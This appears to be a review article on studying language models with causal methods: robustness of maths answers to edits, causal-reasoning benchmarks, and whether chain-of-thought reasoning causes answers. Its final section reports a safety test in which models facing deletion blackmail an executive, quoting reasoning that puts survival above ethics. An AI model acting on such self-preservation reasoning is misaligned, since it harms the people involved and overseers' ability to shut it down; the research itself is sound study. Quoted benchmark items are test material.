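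The smallest models hardly responded to any change in the problems. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two of the larger EleutherAI models, changed their most likely answer almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed, even though their probabilities appeared highly sensitive. The total effect of the numbers on those probabilities was 30 times the direct effect in GPT-J and 1,000 times in GPT-NeoX. Only the largest GPT-3 models, called Davinci, were both sensitive and robust. For Davinci-003, the direct effect of the numbers on the most likely answer was 0.17, which differed from the total effect by 84 per cent.

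On problems with three numbers, Davinci-003's direct effect rose from 0.17 to 0.87. Stolfo and colleagues correctly describe this as instability, but the figure mainly reflects wrong answers. A model that solves both problems in a pair with the same correct result gives the same answer twice, so a model whose answer changes in 87 per cent of pairs can have solved both problems in at most 13 per cent. Davinci-003 could seldom do two operations within a single token, but this doesn't show whether it had picked the right operations.

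Size and training both seemed to matter, but the comparison cannot separate their effects because the Davinci models were by far the largest and had also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. Stolfo and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of it. The gap between total and direct effect was 9.5 per cent for Alpaca and 9.0 per cent for LLaMA, so this tuning made almost no difference. However, Alpaca's instructions were about tasks such as writing emails, and OpenAI had not published the details of its own instruction tuning.

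### New numbers and new names

Later tests let the models write out their working. The best known uses GSM8K, a public collection of school maths questions that was probably in many models' training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also made versions with extra clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The harder version adds a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25 per cent discount on bills above $10, so the same call costs $18. Another set, called NoOp, adds an irrelevant clause.

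Percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops in score as a sign that language models match patterns from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. The results with two extra clauses are weak evidence for this, because those questions are harder and o1-preview's score hardly changed.

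The drop from the first column to the second is also less certain than it looks. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), published by ICLR Blogposts, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point out that the first column rests on only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80 to 93 per cent, so its drop to 82.1 could be chance. They tested each of the 25 models separately and found no significant difference for 21, while three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Taking the models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

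The new questions also contain larger numbers. One original question is about 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this question right 86.6 per cent of the time with numbers of the original size and 82.1 per cent of the time with the larger ones. This 4.5-point drop is nearly as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

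In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these statistical assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question will also solve it with the names changed, so what matters is whether a model that got the original right also gets the renamed version right. The two sides are measuring different things, because average accuracy can stay the same while a name change turns some right answers wrong and as many wrong answers right. Mirzadeh and colleagues are right that such flips reveal fragility, but expecting a solver never to slip is too strict for a model or a person, and failing to meet that standard is poor evidence that the model does not reason at all.

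Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the models and compared each question with its own variants. For every model they estimated

log-odds of a correct answer = aₜ + b × variant + c × γ

where aₜ is the easiness of template t, "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question. For 12 and 13, γ is about 2.2; for 120 and 130 it is about 4.2. Without the term for number size, accuracy changed significantly in 8 of the 20 models, before correction for the number of models tested. With that term included, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. This does not show that the change was zero in those four, since the comparison still depends on 100 original questions.

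The remaining failures had different causes in different models. When Długosz and colleagues asked the small model phi-2 to write a short program for a computer to run, its results on original and new questions no longer differed significantly. This suggests phi-2 had set up the problems correctly but made arithmetic errors. Another small model, gemma-2b, improved when the prompt had it list the given quantities first, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Two models' results changed significantly only with the original prompt format, and these models had little or no trouble with large numbers, which best fits Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation of learned patterns.

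### Irrelevant clauses

In the results with irrelevant clauses, Ivanova and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in accuracy for every model. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause generally did not restore its accuracy.

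In causal terms, the added clause is supposed to change the wording without changing the correct answer. Otherwise, the experiment does not measure robustness. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether the clauses meet this condition. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their NoOp questions, so the re-run used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 questions and GPT-5.5 to judge which were truly irrelevant. GPT-5.5 accepted 117. One rejected clause stated that three of a basketball player's shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change the number of points he scored.

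With all 945 clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost the same drop as the original study reported. With the 117 accepted clauses, the drop was between 0 and 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe the best models. Its data suggest a different explanation, because GPT-4o was also in the original study and the re-run used the version from that time. If GPT-4o's drop also disappears once the ambiguous clauses are removed, the change in results is due to the questions rather than to two years of progress in models.

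However, a clause that misleads language models in general is likely to mislead the auditing model too, which then labels it relevant and removes it. The audit may therefore have discarded real traps along with ambiguous questions. A second auditor, Claude Opus, accepted 36 per cent of the clauses, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-5.5. The two agreed only modestly, but the drop was close to zero with either selection. Human auditors would settle the matter better. Ambiguity also cannot excuse every original error, such as subtracting kiwis for being small, which few people would do.

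### Changing the rules

An experimenter can also keep the problem and change the rules for solving it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) does this for 11 tasks and calls the changed versions counterfactual tasks. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where a column carries over at nine. This comes close to the edit that Stolfo and colleagues could not make, since the numbers and the question stay the same while the operation changes. However, the prompt gains a sentence about the new rule, so a wrong answer could mean that the model ignored or misunderstood that sentence. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked simpler questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9.

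The March 2023 version of GPT-4 passed this check 90 per cent of the time. Working step by step, it added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2 per cent of the time in base 10 and 38.6 per cent in base 9. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. It judged whether chess openings were legal with 88 per cent accuracy under the normal rules and 54 per cent when knights and bishops had swapped places. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 99 to 83 per cent when the premises contradicted common sense. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures tied to familiar conditions, and that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

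They also argue from longer sums. Between two-digit and four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98 to 83 per cent in base 10 and from 39 to 15 per cent in base 9, and they attribute the gentler fall in base 10 to memorised sums. But a general procedure with a fixed error rate per digit would produce a similar contrast. Twice as many digits would square the accuracy, and 0.386 squared is 0.149, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in base 9. (In bases 11 and 16 it did worse than this rule predicts.)

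With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. In base 8, two examples raised it from 60 to 99 per cent. Sixteen examples cannot teach a model the thousands of possible two-digit sums, so GPT-4 must already have had most of a general procedure. The scores without examples measured how readily it used that procedure unaided, not the limit of its ability. Wu and colleagues note that the altered task may also be harder in itself, just as a musician may have to recall a melody in its usual key before transposing it.

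### What such tests can still reveal

Davinci-003 had trouble with three numbers and GPT-4 with base 9, but these results are now out of date. Models have since proved open mathematical conjectures, which is hard to reconcile with the general claim that language models cannot reason logically. However, a model that can solve hard problems may still change its answers to easy ones when irrelevant wording changes.

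School arithmetic is no longer a good test of that stability. If a model gets 98 per cent of the questions right both before and after an edit, at most 4 per cent of its answers can have switched between right and wrong. Harder questions leave more room for an effect to appear. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) therefore includes a method that corrupts the presentation of problems in any maths collection typeset in LaTeX, the standard format for mathematical documents, without anybody having to rewrite them. Irrelevant material is also common outside tests. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) cites evidence that passages retrieved by a search can mislead a model in the same way as an irrelevant sentence in a maths problem. For models whose weights are available, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) examines which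 parts of the network are responsible.

Sensitivity, or whether a model changes its answer when the mathematics changes, needs a separate test. If an edit removes a number that the solution needs, the model should explain that the problem has no answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses school maths problems with missing information or false premises, and its prompt tells the model not to invent an answer. A model that still gives the old number has responded to the familiar form of the question, even if it scores well on the original.

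## Can models answer questions about cause and effect?

The experiments described so far use causal inference to study language models. Researchers also give the models causal questions to answer. Everyday questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer, make a poor test because a model can get them right by repeating what it has read. To avoid this, researchers can specify a causal graph and its probabilities, then calculate the answers to many questions about it. The variables can have any names, including nonsense words.

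### How a graph generates a question

The best-known test of this kind is CLadder (2023). According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item combines a causal graph, a query, an engine that computes the answer, and a template that puts everything into words. Every variable can take two values, and every answer is yes or no.

Here is how one could build such an item, with invented numbers. In the graph, the severity of an illness affects both whether patients get a treatment and whether they recover, and the treatment affects recovery. Severity is therefore a confounder. Half of the patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones, and the recovery rates are:

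| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 50% | 40% |

The next step is to choose a query at one of Pearl's three levels. One associational query is whether treated patients recover more often than untreated ones. Four in five treated patients are severe cases, so their recovery rate is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58 per cent. One in five untreated patients is a severe case, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72 per cent, and the answer is no.

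An interventional query is whether treatment raises the chance of recovery. The adjustment formula weights mild and severe cases by their share of all patients:

P(recovery | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70%

P(recovery | do(untreated)) = 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60%

The answer is now yes, and a model that compared 58 with 72 would get it wrong. An example of a counterfactual query is "Would the patients who were treated have been less likely to recover without treatment?" Their recovery rate would have been 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48 per cent instead of 58, so the answer is again yes. The template then puts the graph and the numbers into ordinary sentences and ends with a question such as "Will treatment increase the chance of recovery?"

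*CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that GPT-4, writing out its reasoning, answered 70.4 per cent of CLadder's questions correctly and 62.1 per cent of the counterfactual ones. On a sample of 100 questions, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models that write a long chain of thought before answering, both scored 92 per cent. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the program used to create CLadder. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 answered 94.7 per cent of these correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5 per cent.

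### From correlations to causes

CLadder gives the model the causal graph. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) poses the reverse problem in a test called Corr2Cause, where the model is given the correlations between variables and judges whether a causal claim follows.

Suppose A correlates with B and B with C, but A and C are independent. If there are no hidden variables and no effects that exactly cancel out, only one graph fits, A → B ← C, so A must directly cause B. Now suppose A and C also correlate, but become independent once B is known. Three graphs fit: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. A directly causes B only in the first, so we can't conclude that it does.

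Jin and colleagues had a program list all 6,325 distinct graphs with two to six variables and group those that imply the same independences. A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every graph of its group. Only about 15 per cent of the claims in the test set are valid, so a model that always answered "no" would be 85 per cent accurate. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of valid claims the model accepts):

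F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100, while tossing a coin would score 20.4.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) seemed to solve the problem. RoBERTa-Large, a small network from 2019, scored 94.7. Jin and colleagues then edited the test in two ways. Paraphrasing the claims lowered its score to 55.5, and renaming the variables by reversing the alphabet (A became Z, B became Y) lowered it to 67.9. A fine-tuned GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 65.0 with the paraphrased claims and to 47.0 with the renamed variables. After the renaming, when RoBERTa-Large accepted a claim that one variable indirectly causes another, it was still right 91 per cent of the time, but it accepted only 30 per cent of the valid claims of this kind.

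Reasoning models did much better without any fine-tuning. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave o3-mini a single prompt outlining a standard procedure for the task, and it scored 66.3. They then split the procedure into four prompts, in which the model links all correlated variables and deletes the links between independent ones, finds the patterns of the form A → B ← C, works out which other arrows have only one possible direction, and judges the claim. This raised o3-mini's score to 83.8 and DeepSeek-R1's from 64.6 to 79.8. Since the prompts supply the method, these scores measure how well a model carries it out. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) found that the gains from a similar step-by-step approach persisted under both renaming and paraphrasing.

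### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models only recite causal statements from their training text. In their example, a scientist can infer from measurements that altitude lowers temperature, but a model can read it on Wikipedia. Observations provably cannot settle interventional questions without causal assumptions, but text contains such assumptions and the conclusions people have drawn from them, so a model can learn answers from it. Zečević and colleagues describe this with a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables are facts about another causal model. Observing the first model's variables can therefore answer interventional questions about the second. They conjecture that whenever a language model gets a causal question right, the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to predict the text.

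Researchers tested models on 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 45 per cent correctly. It answered all of them correctly when the prompt included worked examples, but it may have just imitated the examples. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly without examples, but an earlier version of the questions was online before it was trained, so its training data may have included them.

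The conjecture is hard to refute, because one can always suppose that some training text contained the answer, and Zečević and colleagues concede that proving it is practically infeasible. They are surely right that models learn causal facts from text, just as most people learn that altitude affects temperature without measuring it. But the theorem doesn't support the more interesting claim that models can do nothing else. In CLadder and Corr2Cause, the question states the assumptions, so answering it requires only logic and arithmetic.

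Jin and colleagues designed Corr2Cause partly to test models on questions they cannot answer by recalling facts, since no text states whether an arbitrary A causes an arbitrary B. CLadder has versions that use nonsense words and versions with relationships that contradict common sense. GPT-5.5 scores 94 to 95 per cent on all of them, so it cannot simply be recalling facts about the world.

Clarke and colleagues suspect a different kind of recall. CLadder's program and many of its questions have been public since 2023, so models may have learned patterns in the program's output. In many questions about average treatment effects, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer, though this is also the correct method where there is no confounder. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 86.8 per cent using only features such as the question's length, a few of its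 numbers and whether certain words appeared. Training on 16,000 examples raised the scores of four small language models from between 52 and 64 per cent to above 94 per cent.

They also deleted information that a formal solution needs. Without the background conditions and the description of the graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Without some or all of the probabilities, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because a list of recovery rates by treatment and severity already suggests what to adjust for. A model that has to answer without any numbers can also guess that treatments usually help, and such guesses are little evidence of how it answers when it has the numbers.

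Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely exploit superficial patterns, but their results by question type are partly evidence against this. Some questions concern two independent causes of a common effect, which can be correlated among cases that share the effect. The right answer is always that neither cause affects the other, and the random forest scored 100 per cent by learning this rule. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 69.7 per cent, so it apparently hadn't learned one of the easiest patterns in the data. On counterfactual questions in which fixed rules determine every outcome, the forest scored 48.6 per cent, no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0 per cent with reasoning and 70.1 per cent without it. A model using a memorised shortcut should not benefit so much from writing out the steps. These results suggest that reasoning models calculate many of the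 answers, though familiar patterns may also help.

*CounterBench* (2025) is a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. When Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, every commercial model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, with or without reasoning, while the random forest scored 79.1. They take this as a sign that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. However, such similar scores from models of such different ability could also be due to a problem with the prompt or the scoring.

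### Counterfactuals with a hidden value

One way to exclude recited text is to train a network on no text at all. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks on sequences of numbers generated by

y = βx + u

where β is the same throughout a sequence and u is random noise. The network reads several pairs of x and y, then a pointer to one pair and a new value of x, and predicts what y would have been in that case. Suppose the pairs imply that β is 2, and the chosen pair is x = 3 and y = 7. The noise in that case must have been 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so had x been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. Inferring the noise from what happened is called abduction.

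A 12-layer network with the same design as GPT-2 came close to the smallest possible error on new sequences. Three older kinds of network, which have no attention (the component that lets GPT-2 copy information from earlier in its input), also learned the task, but with larger errors. When Miller and colleagues removed attention from the GPT-2 design, the network did no better than always guessing the average. Depth also helped, since a network with eight attention units spread over eight layers beat one with all eight in a single layer. These results show that the architecture can learn to compute counterfactuals it has never seen. But Miller and colleagues trained the networks on exactly this task, so the results don't show that ordinary training on text produces the same ability.

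Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, tested chatbots on problems that also require abduction. They point out that many supposedly counterfactual tests, including the altered arithmetic of Wu and colleagues, give the model every relevant value, so it only has to solve a new problem. Their own questions use short programs with a hidden random number r. In one program, r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program returned −7 for x = 10, and the question is what it would have returned for x = 20 with the same r. The model has to infer that r was 3, which gives an answer of 23. In the interventional version, the question gives r as 3.

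The accuracy of strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet was 25 to 40 per cent lower when r was hidden. Several values of r can fit the same output, and the table gives the percentage of questions for which a model listed exactly the right set of answers:

| Model | Short if-else program | Longer if-else program | Several hidden numbers | While loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
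| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

Vashishtha and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to failures of abduction. Some of the gap may instead reflect extra work, because the hidden version requires running the program backwards and finding every value that fits. They also count trying all possible values of r as a typical failure, although this method works well for a number between 2 and 8.

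The last two rows compare two ways of training on short if-else programs. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's written solutions helped most with programs like those in training and not at all with loops. Fine-tuning on Corr2Cause had similarly stopped helping when the wording changed. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, improved all four scores. It also helped with school maths problems that have a hidden quantity, such as an unstated service fee, while fine-tuning didn't.

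### Undoing a hypothetical change

All these tests need an answer key. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed a check that doesn't, called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. For example, if Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, he has 25. If he had planted 20, he would have 32. Changing the 20 back to 13 should give 25 again. The model passes if its first and third answers agree, even if both are wrong.

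Lin and colleagues tested six small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On the school maths questions of GSM8K, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent, which the researchers interpret as a sign of memorised answers. On questions about short programs, the models were generally consistent more often than accurate. The check can also be used to filter answers. The model tries again until its first and third answers agree, which took 3.97 attempts on average. Filtering improved accuracy on GSM8K questions with an added condition, but made little difference on the original questions and gave mixed results on altered programs.

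The check has a serious gap as a measure of causal reasoning. A model passes if it ignores the hypothetical change and answers 25 all three times, or if it copies its first answer, which is still in view when it writes the third. Lin and colleagues recognise the danger of copying and suggest running the steps separately where it matters. Catching a model that ignores the change would also require checking the middle answer. Conversely, some models failed because they worded the reversal incorrectly, which is a different error from miscalculating its effect.

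### Which tests are largely solved

CLadder is largely solved, with scores near 95 per cent, and can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. The Corr2Cause scores in the 60s and the results on hidden values in programs come from 2025 models that newer ones have since surpassed, so these results don't show the limits of current models.

CLadder is also a closed test, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, because each question supplies the graph and all the data. An analyst usually has to decide what might cause what. *CausalDS* (2026) tests models as data-science agents. GPT-6 led one of its rankings with a pass rate of 96.1 per cent, compared with 73 to 79 per cent for the next three models. Open-ended questions about what would have happened if circumstances had been different remain harder. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), six leading models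 scored between 52 and 65 on long written answers, which another model graded against criteria for each question. The right answers to these questions can't be formally calculated, so a low score can reflect disagreement with the criteria as well as poor reasoning.

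## Does a model's written reasoning cause its answer?

Models often do better on causal questions when they write out their steps first, as GPT-5.5 did on CLadder. This shows that turning reasoning on helps, but not that the answer depends on what the steps say. The model might reach an answer early and then write steps that fit it, which is called post-hoc reasoning. Researchers test for this by treating the chain of thought as the bank treated the risk note. They keep the question the same, change the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes.

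### Truncation and inserted mistakes

Most later work builds on the tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a chatbot with 175 billion weights, whose reasoning averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. For example, in one problem 30 per cent of a population own a TV and 24 per cent of those own at least four, which is 7.2 per cent of the population. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67.

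The effect depended heavily on the task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, but the model already got 82 to 96 per cent of those right without any reasoning. Two further tests checked whether the reasoning helped through something other than its meaning. Giving the model a row of dots of similar length instead did not raise accuracy, so the extra computation alone did not help. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so its wording probably did not carry hidden information.

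On seven of the eight tasks, a smaller model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because if a model can answer correctly with or without the steps, removing them won't change its answer, even if it used them when they were there. Truncation shows only whether the model needs the reasoning. Inserting a mistake is a better test of whether the model uses it, because the reasoning then points to a different answer from the one the model would have given unaided. By the study's summary measure, mistakes had a larger effect than truncation on all eight tasks.

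Both kinds of test remain in use. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for example, replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis or adds a mistake that implies the opposite answer.

### Four causal graphs

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) used such edits to draw a causal graph for each model and task. The variables are the instruction (Z), the thinking (T), the reasoning steps (X) and the answer (Y). Thinking is the long exploratory text that a reasoning model writes before it presents its steps, and older models have none. They tested for an arrow from steps to answer by replacing the steps with random reasoning and leaving everything else unchanged. They tested for an arrow from instruction to answer by keeping the reasoning and adding a sentence such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong.

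They measured each effect as a share of the largest possible one:

relative effect = fall in accuracy / largest possible fall

If accuracy falls from 99.0 to 65.2 per cent, the relative effect is 33.8 / 99.0, or 34 per cent. They then applied McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose result changed. If many more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the effect is significant. Fu and colleagues drew an arrow if p was below 0.01, which gives four types of graph:

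| Type | Instruction affects answer | Steps affect answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | No | Yes | The model reasons |
| Common cause | Yes | No | The steps explain an answer already chosen |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
| Isolation | No | No | The model has memorised the answer |

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on nine-digit addition, three-digit multiplication and FOLIO, a set of logic problems:

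| Model and task | Unchanged | Random steps | Biased instruction | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 99.8 | 99.4 | 82.6 | Common cause |
| GPT-4, multiplication | 81.6 | 4.0 | 84.8 | Causal chain |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 68.6 | 63.7 | 67.1 | Isolation |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 99.6 | 27.8 | 97.8 | Full connection |
| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | 99.0 | 65.2 | 98.2 | Causal chain |
| DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | 79.9 | 63.7 | 79.4 | Causal chain |

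GPT-4 evidently needed its written steps to multiply but not to add. DeepSeek-R1 followed the random steps even in addition. Randomising its thinking instead lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on every task. However, Fu and colleagues kept the steps fixed when they randomised the thinking, so they measured only its direct effect. If the thinking affects the answer only through the steps, it could determine the answer entirely and still show no effect in this test.

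Five ordinary chatbots had a causal chain in 30 per cent of the combinations of model and task, and five reasoning models had one in 63 per cent. Among the reasoning models, the share was 83 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but 50 per cent for three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. When they trained a small Qwen model this way, the number of tasks with a causal chain rose from one to four out of six.

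Fu and colleagues conclude that the training strengthens genuine causal patterns, but the relative effect of the steps on the answer fell slightly, from 61.2 to 58.7 per cent on average. The new causal chains appeared because the biased instruction no longer had a significant effect on three tasks. On one of them, LogiQA, its relative effect fell only from 3.1 to 1.9 per cent. So the training mostly made this model less suggestible, not more dependent on its reasoning. The addition task was an exception, where the model became more suggestible and the instruction's relative effect rose from 7.2 to 20.4 per cent. Adding irrelevant numbers to maths problems lowered the model's accuracy by 39 per cent before the training and by about 17 per cent after it, which is consistent with the model becoming less suggestible overall.

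### What a missing arrow means

Every token that a language model writes can depend on all the tokens before it, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that all such models are fully connected to some extent. Their graphs therefore show which effects were large enough to detect with the questions they had, and a missing arrow does not mean there is no effect. DeepSeek-R1 gets a different graph for multiplication than for addition because the biased instruction reduced its correct answers by a net four out of 500 in multiplication and nine in addition. Fu and colleagues draw no arrow for a relative effect of 7.1 per cent for GPT-4 on FOLIO, which has 204 questions, but they draw one for an effect of 8.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 on 600 LogiQA questions. The sizes of the effects, with their margins of error, are more informative than the four labels.

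The labels also suggest more than the experiments can show. GPT-3.5 is labelled as isolation in nine-digit addition when its prompt includes four worked examples, but there are far too many such sums for a model to have memorised them. A causal chain is also not obviously the ideal. A model given random steps would do well to ignore them and start again, yet the experiments would then find no causal arrow from its steps to its answer. They would find one if the model had followed the random steps instead.

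Random reasoning is also unlike anything the model would write, so a large drop in accuracy may only reflect the strangeness of the text, and a small drop may mean that the model recognised it as noise. More natural replacements avoid this problem. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives a model reasoning written by another version of the same model. In ten cases, the borrowed reasoning led to a wrong answer on an arithmetic problem that the receiving model could solve without any reasoning. The receiving model gave that wrong answer in all ten. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studies models that choose a direction of travel. It keeps the reasoning plausible and reverses only the conclusion, for example from left to right. The models' decisions deteriorated about as severely as they did with implausible text. However,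 a model could produce both results by copying the conclusion at the end of the reasoning, so neither result shows that the earlier steps matter.

### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan and Macar, with different colleagues, developed an alternative in which the model writes the replacement itself. For *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), they took 20 solutions to hard maths problems by a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence Sᵢ, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They kept only the continuations from before it in which the new sentence Tᵢ differed in meaning from Sᵢ, and compared the final answers:

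importance(Sᵢ) = KL[ p(answer | Tᵢ instead of Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ) ]

Truncation and resampling give different results. When Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and forced an answer, calculations had the largest effect. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effect. This difference can arise when, for example, a model decides to check its result by converting a number to decimal. An answer forced right after that decision is no better than before, so the decision seems unimportant and the calculation that follows seems to produce the whole improvement. But once the model has made the decision, it will nearly always carry out the calculation, and if one version of the calculation is deleted, it will write another.

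Resampling gives the total effect of a sentence, including the effect of everything it leads the model to write later. To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured how the predicted tokens of each later sentence changed. The two measures agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds that the blocking scores predict annotated links between steps no better than picking the nearest steps does. The scores could still be accurate, because a step can follow logically from another without the model having used it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that blocking one sentence at a time misses effects that appear only when several are blocked together.

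### Self-preservation and blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applies resampling to a well-known safety test. The model plays an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The presence of such a sentence does not establish that self-preservation caused the blackmail.

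Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Deleting a sentence about survival is not enough, because the model may make the same point again further on. They therefore replaced each recurrence as well, and counted how many replacements it took before the idea stayed away. They call this number the sentence's resilience. A second importance measure then compares the original outcome with runs in which the idea never reappears:

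importance++(Sᵢ) = KL[ p(outcome | no later sentence resembles Sᵢ) ‖ p(outcome | Sᵢ) ]

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four replacements. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Moving the chance of blackmail from 50 to 53 or 54 per cent would produce an effect of roughly 0.003. Two sets of 100 runs from the same evenly split distribution would differ by at least 0.01 on average through chance, so the self-preservation sentences had practically no effect. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

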